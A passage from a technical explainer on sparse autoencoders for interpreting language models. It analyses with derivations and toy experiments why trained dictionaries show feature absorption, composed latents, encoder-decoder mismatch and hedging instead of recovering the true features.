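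*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a weaker but more general claim. It proves that hierarchies produce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training loss, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. In its example, one latent responds to "Border Collie" and another responds to the three remaining breeds. Training could get stuck in such a pattern even if a better solution existed.

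Suppose a parent of strength 1 has two children, also of strength 1, that absorb shares δ1 and δ2 of its direction. When both children are present, the parent's latent must output 1 − δ1 − δ2, which can't be negative, so the shares can't add up to more than 1. Two children that sometimes occur together therefore can't both absorb the parent in full. A single token can't be both "short" and "snake", so this limit doesn't prevent the features for individual words from each absorbing "starts with S" in full.

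If the two children sometimes occur together and are equally common, the L1 penalty within this family is lowest when each child absorbs half of the parent. The parent's latent then fires at half strength when one child is present and not at all when both are.

### How the strengths of the two features decide the outcome

So far both features have had strength 1. Now let the parent have strength a1 and the child strength a2 on an input where both are active. After subtraction, the codes are a1 − δa2 and a2, and the length-weighted L1 cost is

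a1 + a2(√(1 + δ²) − δ).

The expression in brackets equals 1 for the atomic basis, 0.62 for δ = 0.5 and 0.41 for δ = 1. It keeps falling as δ rises, and it exceeds 1 when δ is negative, which corresponds to adding codes. The L1 penalty is therefore always lowest at the largest δ that the data allow. As the previous section showed, this limit is the smallest ratio a1/a2 that occurs.

| Ratio of parent to child when both are active | Largest possible δ | Lowest L0 cost | Lowest L1 cost |
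|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal to ρ | ρ | Full absorption, δ = ρ | Full absorption, δ = ρ |
| Varies continuously but never falls below ρ > 0 | ρ | Tie between all possible values of δ | δ = ρ |
| Comes arbitrarily close to zero | 0 | Tie between the atomic basis and all dictionaries that add codes | The atomic basis |

With a fixed ratio, all activation vectors that contain the child lie along the direction d2 + ρd1. One latent can represent all of them while the parent's latent stays inactive, so both penalties favour absorption.

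If the ratio between the two features' strengths varies, one direction cannot represent both. Suppose the child always has strength 1 and the parent's strength is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The largest possible δ is then 0.5, and the parent's latent supplies the rest, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both latents fire on practically every such input, so L0 is the same as in the atomic basis, but the average L1 norm falls from 2 to about 1.62. The parent's latent still detects the parent, but its activation is 0.5 below the parent's true strength whenever the child is present.

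The L0 tie holds only for exact reconstruction. Switching off a unit-length latent with activation z adds z² to the squared error and reduces the L0 penalty by λ, so dropping activations smaller than √λ can lower the total loss. Subtraction makes the parent's activations smaller, so more of them fall below √λ.

Exact reconstruction rules out absorption when the ratio can come arbitrarily close to zero, as it can in the model of Peng and colleagues. For hierarchies that are common enough in the data, their recovery theorem guarantees latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. It does not guarantee that the decoder directions match the feature directions, although their theorem for features without a hierarchy guarantees both. The code-adding dictionaries are the reason for this omission, since they differ from the atomic basis only in the child's direction and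 the parent's activations.

Determining which case describes a language model requires measuring its feature strengths. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates artificial activations from known features, offers two ways to set a child feature's strength. By default, the child's strength does not depend on how strongly its parent fires, so the ratio can become very small if the parent sometimes fires weakly. The other option multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average strength. The parent's strength then cancels out of the ratio, which is fixed if the child's strength has no other source of variation.

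*SynthSAEBench* motivates the second option with the example of dog breeds, whose features should fire more strongly when the "dog" feature does. It suggests that independent strengths may be unrealistic for many concepts. If so, the more realistic hierarchies are also more prone to absorption.

### What TopK does with a freed slot

A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, so turning off a latent lowers its loss only if the freed slot can be used to represent something else. In the running example with k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so their training losses are equal. With k = 1, the atomic basis can represent only one of the two features on "short", which gives a squared error of 1 on 5% of inputs, while full absorption has no error.

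Slots can also run short when k is larger. Suppose k is 2 and a third feature, with its own latent and a perpendicular direction, is active on "short". The atomic basis needs three latents, so it must drop one. After absorption, one latent covers both "short" and "starts with S", which leaves the second slot for the third feature. Absorption lowers reconstruction error here by making the code sparser.

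Chanin and colleagues tested this with a batch TopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of active latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. They used 12 perpendicular features. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. Each of the other 10 was independently active on 15% of inputs.

The atomic basis needs an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 active latents. With full absorption, a single latent represents the parent and child when they occur together, so the average falls to 1.90. The experiment's budget was an average of 2, which was enough for the absorbed dictionary but not for the atomic basis, and the trained autoencoder showed clear absorption. A budget above 2.14 would have removed this incentive, but it would not have favoured the atomic basis either.

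### The four-feature experiments

Chanin and colleagues isolated the effect of the hierarchy in their main toy experiment. They drew four perpendicular unit directions at random in a 50-dimensional space, one for each feature, and gave every feature strength 1 when active. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%. They used 100 million activation vectors to train an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty.

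When the four features were active independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them in both encoder and decoder. The researchers then made one change, allowing feature 1 to be active only when feature 0 was, and kept feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two feature directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained correct.

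The baseline result predicts both outcomes. In the independent run, the directions that occur alone are the four feature directions. In the hierarchical run, the sum of features 0 and 1 replaces feature 1.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post on these experiments, reports that a single latent fires on an input where features 0 and 1 are both present. Its activation is 1.42, very close to the √2 that the calculation gives for a decoder direction of length 1.

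Features can co-occur without absorption, so the post's warning that it will happen whenever they do is too broad. In the independent run, features 0 and 1 were both active on about 1.25% of inputs without any absorption. The difference was that feature 1 also occurred without feature 0, on about 3.75% of inputs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a similar result for two positively correlated features that each sometimes occur without the other. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature recovered both.

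Features in a language model normally overlap, but perpendicular features do not, so the post repeats the hierarchical run with ten features in nine dimensions. Each pair of directions had a cosine of roughly 0.1 or −0.1. The same pattern appeared, but it required a much heavier L1 penalty than before.

Another run tests the role of strength. The researchers let the strength of the parent vary around 1 and kept the child's at 1. They call the result partial absorption, because the parent's latent often still fires when the child is present, but only weakly:

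| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The δ family reproduces these numbers. If the child's decoder direction has length 1, its activation should be √(1 + δ²), so 1.27 corresponds to a δ of about 0.78. The parent's latent should then output 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 at a parent strength of 1.00 and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 at 0.90, which matches the observed values. At a strength of 0.75, the difference is −0.03, so the ReLU outputs zero. Chanin and colleagues describe the weak activation of the parent's latent as a correction, because the child's latent always adds parent and child in the same proportion, even when the parent is stronger.

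The exact theory stops applying in the last row, where the parent's strength sometimes fell below 0.78. Exact reconstruction would have required a smaller δ, but the autoencoder learned a larger one, which caused a small error on inputs with an unusually weak parent and lowered the L1 penalty on the rest. So in practice, the limit on absorption seems to depend on the low end of the usual range of ratios, and a few extreme inputs do not prevent absorption.

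The blog post gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and the paper gives a variance of 0.1, so it is unclear how rare those inputs were. For a normal distribution, about 1.5% of parent strengths would fall below 0.78 in the first case and about 25% in the second. The first seems more likely, since the reduction in L1 would hardly make up for errors on a quarter of the inputs that contain the child.

Chanin and colleagues also saw partial absorption when the child feature occurred with its parent only 95% of the time. This could not happen under exact reconstruction either.

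### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

In an autoencoder that has fully absorbed a feature, the parent's and child's latents each have different encoder and decoder directions. The parent's latent has the decoder direction d1 but the encoder weights d1 − d2, so it switches off when the child appears. The child's latent has the encoder weights d2 but the decoder direction d1 + d2, so it detects only the child but adds both features to the reconstruction.

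This asymmetry follows from the angle between the decoder directions. A latent's encoder weights measure its contribution exactly only if they are perpendicular to the other latent's decoder direction. In the atomic basis, d1 and d2 are perpendicular, so each latent's encoder weights can point along its own decoder direction. After full absorption, the decoder directions are only 45° apart, so the encoder weights must point in a different direction from the decoder. If the decoder directions form an angle θ, the cosine between each latent's encoder weights and its own decoder direction is sin θ, which is 1 for the atomic basis and about 0.71 after full absorption.

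Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this mismatch between encoder and decoder to detect absorption, but caution that it may have other causes. Overlapping feature directions can also produce a mismatch, though moderate overlap has little effect. Two features with a cosine of 0.1 between them would still give an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.995.

More seriously, absorption can be complete even when the mismatch between encoder and decoder is small. If the child is always five times as strong as its parent, full absorption requires a δ of only 0.2. The parent's latent then does not activate whenever the child is present, but the encoder-decoder cosine is still 0.98.

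Zhang and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of a group of latents in Pythia-160M. They treat this as evidence against hedging, in which a latent takes in part of a correlated feature because the dictionary has too few latents. But according to *Feature Hedging*, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption makes them differ. The measurement doesn't rule out absorption either, because with perpendicular features, full absorption would produce a cosine of 0.94 if the parent had a little over a third of the child's strength.

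If absorption depends on the mismatch, removing the mismatch should prevent absorption. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up blog post, discusses tied autoencoders, which use the same weights for encoding and decoding. In the running example, tied latents with the directions d1 and d1 + d2, both scaled to length 1, would interfere with each other. On "short", the first latent would output 1 even though the second already adds the parent's direction, so the reconstruction would contain that direction twice. On other S words, the second latent would output 0.71 when it should output 0.

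The expected squared error would be 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15, compared with zero for the atomic basis. Adjusting the biases could reduce this error, but no bias could turn off the first latent only for "short", because that latent receives the same input from every word that starts with S.

*Broken Latents* concludes that tied autoencoders are biased toward perpendicular latents because they have no other way to reduce interference. Tying the weights restored the atomic basis in the four-feature hierarchy. It also recovered the feature directions in the run with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was no longer exact.

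The same researchers then trained tied autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, and still found latents that appeared to mix features. They reproduced the problem in toy models by giving a tied autoencoder fewer latents than features. Tying the encoder and decoder weights therefore does not guarantee that a latent represents a single feature.

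## Composed latents: one latent for a frequent combination

Absorption requires a child feature that never occurs without its parent, but "French text" and "text about cooking" each occur without the other. In the earlier example, 20% of inputs were French only, 5% were about cooking only, and 5% were both. If the autoencoder has two latents, the atomic basis has the lowest L1 and L0 penalties on these data. With a third latent, it no longer does, because that latent can take the direction d1 + d2.

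### What a third latent saves

Let both features have strength 1 and perpendicular unit directions. The following three latents reconstruct every input exactly:

| Latent | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| French only | ReLU(d1·x − d2·x) | d1 |
| Cooking only | ReLU(d2·x − d1·x) | d2 |
| Both | ReLU(d1·x + d2·x − 1) | d1 + d2 |

On a French recipe, the first two latents output 0 and the third outputs 1. The L0 penalty for that input falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2. Averaged over all inputs, the L0 penalty falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and the L1 penalty from 0.35 to about 0.32.

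The features in this example are positively correlated, but they don't have to be. If they occurred independently on 25% and 10% of inputs, they would still coincide on 2.5%, and the third latent would save half as much.

The original French latent now fails to fire on one in five French inputs, and the original cooking latent fails to fire on half of cooking texts. In absorption, only the parent's latent fails in this way.

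Now let the strengths on a joint input be a1 and a2, and call the smaller one m. The composed latent can supply m of each feature, at an L1 cost of √2·m. The latent for the stronger feature supplies the rest, which is a1 + a2 − 2m. The total is therefore lower than the atomic cost a1 + a2 by

(2 − √2)m ≈ 0.59m.

As with absorption, the saving shrinks if the directions overlap.

| Strengths | L1 cost, atomic latents only | L1 cost with the composed latent | L0 cost, atomic latents only | L0 cost with the composed latent |
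|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.21 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 2 | 2 |

A composed latent lowers the L1 penalty whenever both features are present, but it lowers L0 only when their strengths have exactly the ratio built into its direction, because any other ratio leaves a remainder that needs a second latent. If the ratio is always 2 to 1, the direction 2d1 + d2 removes one active latent from every joint input. If the ratio varies continuously, any single direction matches only a negligible share of joint inputs, so L0 stays at 2 on nearly all of them.

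Allowing some reconstruction error weakens this contrast. With an L0 penalty of weight λ, ignoring the remainder lowers the total loss when (a1 − a2)²/2 is less than λ. For λ = 0.01 and independent strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, this condition holds for roughly a quarter of joint inputs.

The formula gives the L1 saving for the best possible codes, which a standard encoder can't always produce when the strengths vary. Suppose the data include French alone at strength 1, cooking alone at strength 1, and a mixture with 0.5 of each. The mixture's activation vector lies halfway between the other two. A ReLU latent that is zero at two points is also zero everywhere on the line segment between them, so no latent can be active on the mixture and inactive on both single features.

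Peng and colleagues illustrate the opposite pressure, toward atoms, with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, this person needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the unwanted part. The two words "tree" and "sidewalk" would describe both scenes with no increase in vocabulary. But the argument relies on the vocabulary being small, since a larger one can contain "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The assumptions of their theorem on efficient dictionaries rule out having all three, because the corresponding vectors d1, d2 and d1 + d2 are linearly dependent.

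### Colours and shapes

The usual example of composed latents is a set of coloured shapes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) takes such examples from Thorpe (1989) to discuss how neurons might represent combinations. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts the example.

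Suppose every input contains one of three colours and one of three shapes. A blue square activates two latents in a dictionary of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one latent in a dictionary of nine, with one for each combination. If the six feature directions are perpendicular and every feature has strength 1, the larger dictionary reduces the L1 norm of the activations from 2 to √2 on every input.

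With more attributes, the saving grows, but the number of latents grows much faster. Assume three values for each attribute, as before:

| Attributes | Atomic latents | Active | L1 cost | Fully composed latents | Active | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 81 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 59,049 | 1 | 3.16 |

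An autoencoder can also compose attributes only partially. With four attributes, it could compose the first with the second and the third with the fourth. That takes 18 latents, only six more than the atomic basis, and halves the number of active latents from four to two. Going from two active latents to one would take another 63 latents, so the first compositions remove far more active latents for each latent added.

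Composition sometimes needs no spare latents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay written at Apollo Research, gives an example with two colours and two shapes. A dictionary with one latent per feature and a dictionary with one latent per combination both have four latents, but the composed one has one active latent per input instead of two. According to the essay, adjusting the sparsity penalty probably would not help, since the composed dictionary is sparser at any setting. The baseline result does not apply here because no colour occurs without a shape.

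The nine-latent dictionary works only when colour and shape have equal strength. Each composed latent adds the same amount of both, so the nine latents cannot reproduce a strong blue with a faint square. Exact reconstruction would require adding back at least some of the atomic latents, and most inputs would then have two active latents again. The L1 penalty would still be lower than in the atomic basis.

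Inputs with several objects create another ambiguity. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a sum of features does not record which ones belong together. A red circle next to a blue square produces the same sum as a blue circle next to a red square. The composed latents for either pair of objects reconstruct this sum exactly, with the same L1 and L0 norms, so the active latents may represent two objects that aren't in the input.

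Wattenberg and Viégas also consider networks that bind features by multiplying them, which turns m possible features into m² possible combinations. Many of these would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. In their example, "inspiring architecture", the combination may be too rare to find even if both parts are common enough. Their argument concerns what the network represents, while the colour and shape example concerns what the sparsity penalty rewards, but the same counting applies. With ten attributes, each with three equally likely values, each full combination occurs on one input in 59,049, so a latent for it would reduce the average penalty very little.

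With an unlimited number of latents, an autoencoder could keep adding composed latents for more and more specific combinations. Smith cites a remark by Gao and colleagues that the limit of infinite width is uninteresting because the autoencoder could learn one latent for each data point. In practice the number of latents is finite, so each composed latent leaves one fewer for other uses.

### A common pair or a rare feature

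Demian Till described this competition in 2024. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) summarizes his argument and sets out to test it. Suppose an autoencoder has three latents and the network has three features, two common and one rare. We want one latent for each feature. But if the two common features often occur together, the third latent may lower the loss more by representing their sum than by representing the rare feature. The rare feature then has no latent, and someone reading the dictionary can't tell that it exists.

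To find where the two uses are equally good, we need to know how much a latent for the rare feature lowers the expected loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) calculate this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature of strength 1 with no latent causes a squared error of 1 each time it occurs. With its own latent, it causes no error but adds a sparsity penalty of λ. If the feature occurs with probability p3, the latent therefore lowers the expected loss by p3(1 − λ).

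A latent for the common pair lowers it by λp11(2 − √2), so the pair wins when

p3 < p11 · λ(2 − √2)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.1 and p11 = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.0586/0.9, or about 0.33%. The L1 penalty slightly underestimates activations, and accounting for this lowers the figure to 0.31%. So the slot goes to a pair that occurs on 5% of inputs rather than to any missing feature that occurs on less than about 0.3%.

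So the pair has to be about 15 times as common as the missing feature. This condition is easy to meet in a large dictionary. If 50 of 100,000 latents are active at a time, the average latent fires on 0.05% of inputs. A pair that occurs on 0.8% of inputs would then be worth more than a missing feature that occurs on 0.05%.

The threshold depends heavily on λ, rising to 2.9% at λ = 0.5 and falling to 0.03% at λ = 0.01. Lowering λ therefore protects rare features, but it also makes the codes less sparse and so harder to read. With an L0 penalty and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56% if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio, because a latent for the pair then reduces the penalty by a full λ on each joint input. If the ratio varies and reconstruction is exact, the pair latent doesn't reduce the penalty at all, so a latent for the rare feature always gives the lower loss.

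Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent represents a single feature, which rules out composed latents. Under that assumption, when every feature is either on or off, the best autoencoder with N latents represents the N most common features. In Till's argument, a latent can also represent a common pair of features, and some of these pairs take priority over rare features.

When the two features vary in strength, there could be more candidates for composed latents, because d1 + d2, 2d1 + d2 and d1 + 2d2 each suit a different ratio. For independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty on a joint input is 1 with the atomic latents and about 0.80 with a latent for d1 + d2 added. No dictionary can bring it below 0.77, the average length of the activation vector. The first composed latent therefore achieves more than four fifths of the possible reduction, and further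 latents for the same pair reduce the penalty much less.

Michaud and colleagues studied a similar kind of crowding with features that fill a curve or surface instead of a single direction. When they trained L1 autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens. They then simulated an autoencoder with 100 million latents in which the loss for the most common feature fell this slowly with more latents. It learned only 3 million features because most of its latents went to the most common one.

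The effect largely disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which the limits of the encoder may explain. A latent that fires on a short vector in one direction also fires on long vectors in neighbouring directions, so it can't respond only to a narrow range of directions. The same limit should make large numbers of latents less likely for one pair of features with varying strengths.

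### The two-dimensional experiment

Anders and colleagues built the smallest data set in which composition could occur. It has two groups of two features, x1 and x2 in one and y1 and y2 in the other, like two colours and two shapes. Each input contains one feature from each group, and the four combinations are equally common. A small network first compresses each input to two numbers. It learned to place x1 and x2 at opposite ends of one axis and y1 and y2 at opposite ends of the perpendicular axis, so each of the four combinations falls in its own quadrant.

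The researchers then trained L1 autoencoders on these two-dimensional activations, with four latents and decoder directions of length 1. The atomic basis has latents along the axes, while the composed dictionary has them along the diagonals. There are as many pairs as features, so composition requires no spare latents, as in the Apollo example.

They tried three versions of the data:

- Equal strengths: the two features on an input always had the same strength. In the setting they examined most closely, all five training runs preferred composed directions, and only one run found even a single true feature.
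- Independent strengths: the strength of one feature said nothing about the other. Almost every run learned the diagonals, more cleanly than before. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found true features, but other runs at the same settings found composed ones with a lower loss.
- Mostly single features: 75% of inputs contained one feature alone, and strengths were again independent. More runs found the true features, but many did not, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty weight predicted which would.

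The researchers concluded that the L1 penalty can make autoencoders learn composed features even when the true features occur alone in most inputs. They also tried penalizing decoder directions that were not perpendicular, as Till had proposed, but this didn't help. The diagonals are as perpendicular to each other as the axes are, so the penalty is the same for both pairs.

Two commenters disputed the interpretation. The first argued that the autoencoder receives only points in a plane, not the original axes, and that a different set of features could have generated the same points. On this view, finding four suitable directions is a success. The second went further and argued that the diagonals were the natural axes of the data in the first two versions, because they are the principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance) and give a lower L1 penalty.

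The claim about principal components is wrong. In both versions, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have the same variance and no correlation, so the variance is equal in every direction and there are no preferred components. The L1 argument is sound, because when both strengths equal a, the L1 penalty is 2a for the atomic code and √2·a for the diagonal code.

Independent strengths take a little more work. Let them be a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the axes, the L1 cost is a + b, which averages 1. On the diagonals, it is

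(a + b)/√2 + |a − b|/√2 = √2 · max(a, b).

The larger of the two strengths averages 2/3, so this comes to about 0.94. The diagonals win, by 6%.

An input with a single feature of strength a costs a on the axes and √2·a on the diagonals, because it lies halfway between two diagonal latents. The averages are 0.50 and 0.71. If q is the share of single-feature inputs, the two dictionaries cost the same when

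(1 − q)(1 − 0.943) = q(0.707 − 0.5),

which gives q ≈ 0.22. Once more than about 22% of inputs contain one feature alone, the axes are cheaper. With equal strengths the switch comes later, at about 59%.

| Strengths | Single-feature inputs | L1 cost, axes | L1 cost, diagonals | L0 cost, axes | L0 cost, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent | None | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
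| Independent | 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 2 |

These figures assume exact reconstruction. They support the second commenter on the first two versions, where the L1 penalty does favour the diagonals. In the third version, the atomic basis has an 18% lower L1 penalty, so the penalty can't be the reason that many runs missed it. More likely, training converged to a solution that wasn't the best available.

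Till made a similar point in the comments about the first version, where the best decoder directions lie exactly on the diagonals but few runs reached them. Till suspected that an autoencoder with so few parameters easily gets stuck. This might also be relevant to a result that puzzled the researchers, who found composed features more consistently with independent strengths even though the features were less tightly linked. The L1 penalty would lead us to expect the reverse, since the diagonals reduce it by 29% with equal strengths and only 6% with independent ones.

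With an L0 penalty instead, the two dictionaries would tie in the second version, because both use two latents on nearly every pair. Even a small share of single-feature inputs would then give the axes the lower penalty.

The 22% threshold exists because four latents have to represent both the single features and the pairs. An autoencoder with eight latents could have one for each axis and each diagonal. The average L1 penalty would then be 0.50 for a single feature and about 0.80 for a pair. Composed latents would lower the overall L1 penalty whenever some inputs contain pairs, provided the encoder can compute these codes.

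Anders agreed with the second commenter that the true features of the first data set were not the ones the researchers had intended, so the autoencoder had not really learned composed features there. The second result had surprised Anders, who accepted the commenter's explanation that the diagonals were the principal components, although the L1 penalty is what favours them. Anders also came to doubt that using two groups with one active feature each was the best way to study the problem.

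However, Anders did not accept that a rotated basis is harmless. In the toy data, adding and subtracting the learned directions recovers the originals. But a language model's dictionary might contain separate latents for "the" in many different contexts, with no obvious way to recover the model's general feature for "the", if it has one.

### Many independent features

Two dimensions are an unusual setting, and Anders reported early signs that larger dictionaries got stuck less often. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. Their toy data had between 10 and 100 features in 50 dimensions, with nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature had strength 1 and occurred independently on 20% of inputs. They trained L1 autoencoders with up to 100 latents, so some had ten times as many latents as features. Chanin and colleagues had recovered independent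 features in a toy model with no spare latents, which left open what spare latents would do.

For every pair of features, Bolik and colleagues recorded which latents fired on each feature alone and which fired on the two together. In the atomic basis, the latents that fire on the pair are the union of the two single-feature sets. If a composed latent replaces both sets, the overlap with that union is zero. The average overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1, and it stayed high in wide autoencoders in a repeat of the test with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

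So composed latents did not become dominant, although any two features occurred together on 4% of inputs and there was often room for extra latents. One reason may be that composed latents interfere with one another. If latents for A + B and A + C both fire on an input that contains A, B and C, the reconstruction includes A twice. An autoencoder can avoid this by composing only pairs that have no feature in common.

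Ten features form 45 pairs, but at most five of these pairs can have no features in common. If an autoencoder learned a composed latent for each of five such pairs and handled everything else atomically, the average overlap would still be 40/45, or 0.89. With 100 features, composing 50 of the 4,950 pairs would lower the average by only 1%. The experiment therefore rules out composed latents for most pairs, but a few dozen could exist with little effect on the average over all pairs.

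## Mixing caused by reconstruction error or too few latents

The baseline result assumed that the autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly and has a latent for every feature. Trained autoencoders satisfy neither assumption. Their training objective allows some reconstruction error when it increases sparsity enough, and a language model probably represents more features than any dictionary has latents.

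### A small tilt toward a frequent companion

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each of two perpendicular features of strength 1, and each feature sometimes occurs alone. If reconstruction must be exact, a single input with only feature 2 is enough to keep d1 out of the second decoder direction. If some error is allowed, the second direction can become d2 + δd1, with latent 1 falling by δ when both features are present, as in the absorption proof.

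On joint inputs, this again lowers the L1 cost by about δ without any error. When only feature 2 is present, latent 2 adds an unwanted δd1. Latent 1 would have to be negative to cancel it, so the squared error is δ². The expected loss therefore changes by about

p01δ² − λp11δ.

The error grows with the square of δ and the saving grows with δ itself, so for small δ the saving is always larger. The loss is lowest at

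δ ≈ λp11/(2p01),

provided this is small. The atomic basis is thus the exact optimum only in the limit where λ goes to zero.

In the example of French text and cooking, p11 and p01 are both 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the cooking direction tilts toward French by 0.05, or about three degrees. The French direction tilts toward cooking by only λp11/(2p10) = 0.0125, because French occurs alone four times as often as cooking does. The tilt is large when a feature rarely occurs alone.

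Under an L0 penalty, a small tilt does not lower the loss, but a jump to full absorption can. The jump reduces the penalty by λ on each joint input and adds a squared error of ½ on each input with only feature 2. When inputs with only feature 2 are rare, the jump lowers the total loss once λ exceeds roughly p01/(2p11).

### The child that occurs alone 5% of the time

The formula can be compared with the toy run in which the child occurs with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the activations for two penalty weights:

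| Input | Parent's latent, λ = 0.005 | Child's latent, λ = 0.005 | Parent's latent, λ = 0.02 | Child's latent, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child alone | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

The tilt goes in the predicted direction and grows with the penalty, but it is far larger than predicted. Since p11/p01 is 19, the formula gives a δ of 0.05 at the lower penalty and 0.19 at the higher one, while the activations imply about 0.39 and 1. In the version of the run that Chanin and colleagues published, the parent's latent outputs 0.67 when both features are present, which implies a δ of about 0.33. The paper states only one penalty weight for its L1 toy experiments, 0.00003, for which the formula would give a tilt of 0.0003.

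A different scaling of the loss in the training code doesn't explain the gap. An L1 penalty lowers activations by about λ/2, and the parent latent's activation is still 1.00 at the lower setting, so the effective λ can hardly exceed 0.01. That would allow a tilt of at most 0.1. Full absorption has a lower loss than the atomic basis only when λ is above about 0.044, so it isn't optimal at λ = 0.02 either. Both runs in the table would fit if the child occurred alone in about 0.5% of its appearances instead of 5%, but neither description suggests this. Training may also have stopped at a suboptimal solution.

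The blog post also reports that, at the higher penalty, the encoder of the child's latent responds to the parent as well as the child, and it has no explanation for this. A geometric explanation is that a latent whose direction is halfway between d1 and d2 should output 1.41 when both features are present, 0.71 for the child alone (the closest it can get to reconstructing the child), and 0 for the parent alone. A ReLU latent can do this with an encoder weight of 0.71 on the parent, a weight of 1.41 on the child and a bias of −0.71. When the child never occurs alone, the encoder does not need to distinguish that case from both features being present, so it can ignore the parent.

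### Hedging: one latent for two features

In the tilt, both features have latents. In hedging, the dictionary has too few, and the latent for one feature takes in part of the other. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues studied the smallest case, an L1 autoencoder with a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs. The researchers varied how often feature 2 accompanied it:

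| Relation | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is on | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 at λ = 0.001, feature 1 alone at λ = 0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

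In the independent run, the learned decoder bias included 0.2 times the direction of feature 2, which is the average amount of that feature in the data. This suggests that in all four runs, the bias supplies the expected amount of feature 2 when the latent is off, and the decoder direction adds the change in that amount when the latent is on. That change is 0 in the independent run, 0.2 in the hierarchical run, 0.1 in the positively correlated run and −0.1 in the anti-correlated run, and the signs match the results.

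For the hierarchical run, we can also calculate the size without biases. Let the latent use the unit direction cos θ d1 + sin θ d2 for both encoding and decoding. It captures cos²θ of the squared length of an input with the parent alone, and (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 + sin 2θ of an input with both. The average captured,

p10 cos²θ + p11(1 + sin 2θ),

is largest when tan 2θ = 2p11/p10. With p10 = 0.20 and p11 = 0.05, θ is about 13 degrees, and the latent contains 0.24 as much of the child as of the parent. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much.

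A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent hedging. The child occurs only with its parent, so a latent that responds to both fires on the same inputs as a latent for the parent alone. Penalizing the size of the activations doesn't prevent hedging either. For a given direction, the best activation is the input's projection onto that direction minus λ/2, and the loss falls by the square of this activation. Turning the latent slightly toward the child increases the projection of joint inputs in proportion to the angle, but reduces the projection of parent-only inputs only in proportion to the square of the angle. Some hedging therefore lowers the loss at any penalty weak enough for the latent to fire. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss of a tied autoencoder with λ at 0 and at 0.1, once with the parent mostly alone and once with it mostly accompanied by the child. In every case, the minimum lay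 between d1 and d1 + d2.

The penalty can help with positively correlated features because feature 2 also occurs alone, on 7.5% of inputs in this run. An encoder that responds to feature 2 makes the latent fire on those inputs too, and a strong penalty discourages this. This explains the encoder better than the decoder. Adding some of feature 2 to the decoder direction does not make the latent fire more often, so the rule still predicts a decoder component of about 0.1 at the higher penalty, where the researchers report no hedging. For anti-correlated features, the encoder responds negatively to feature 2, which never makes the latent fire on more inputs, and a stronger penalty had no effect.

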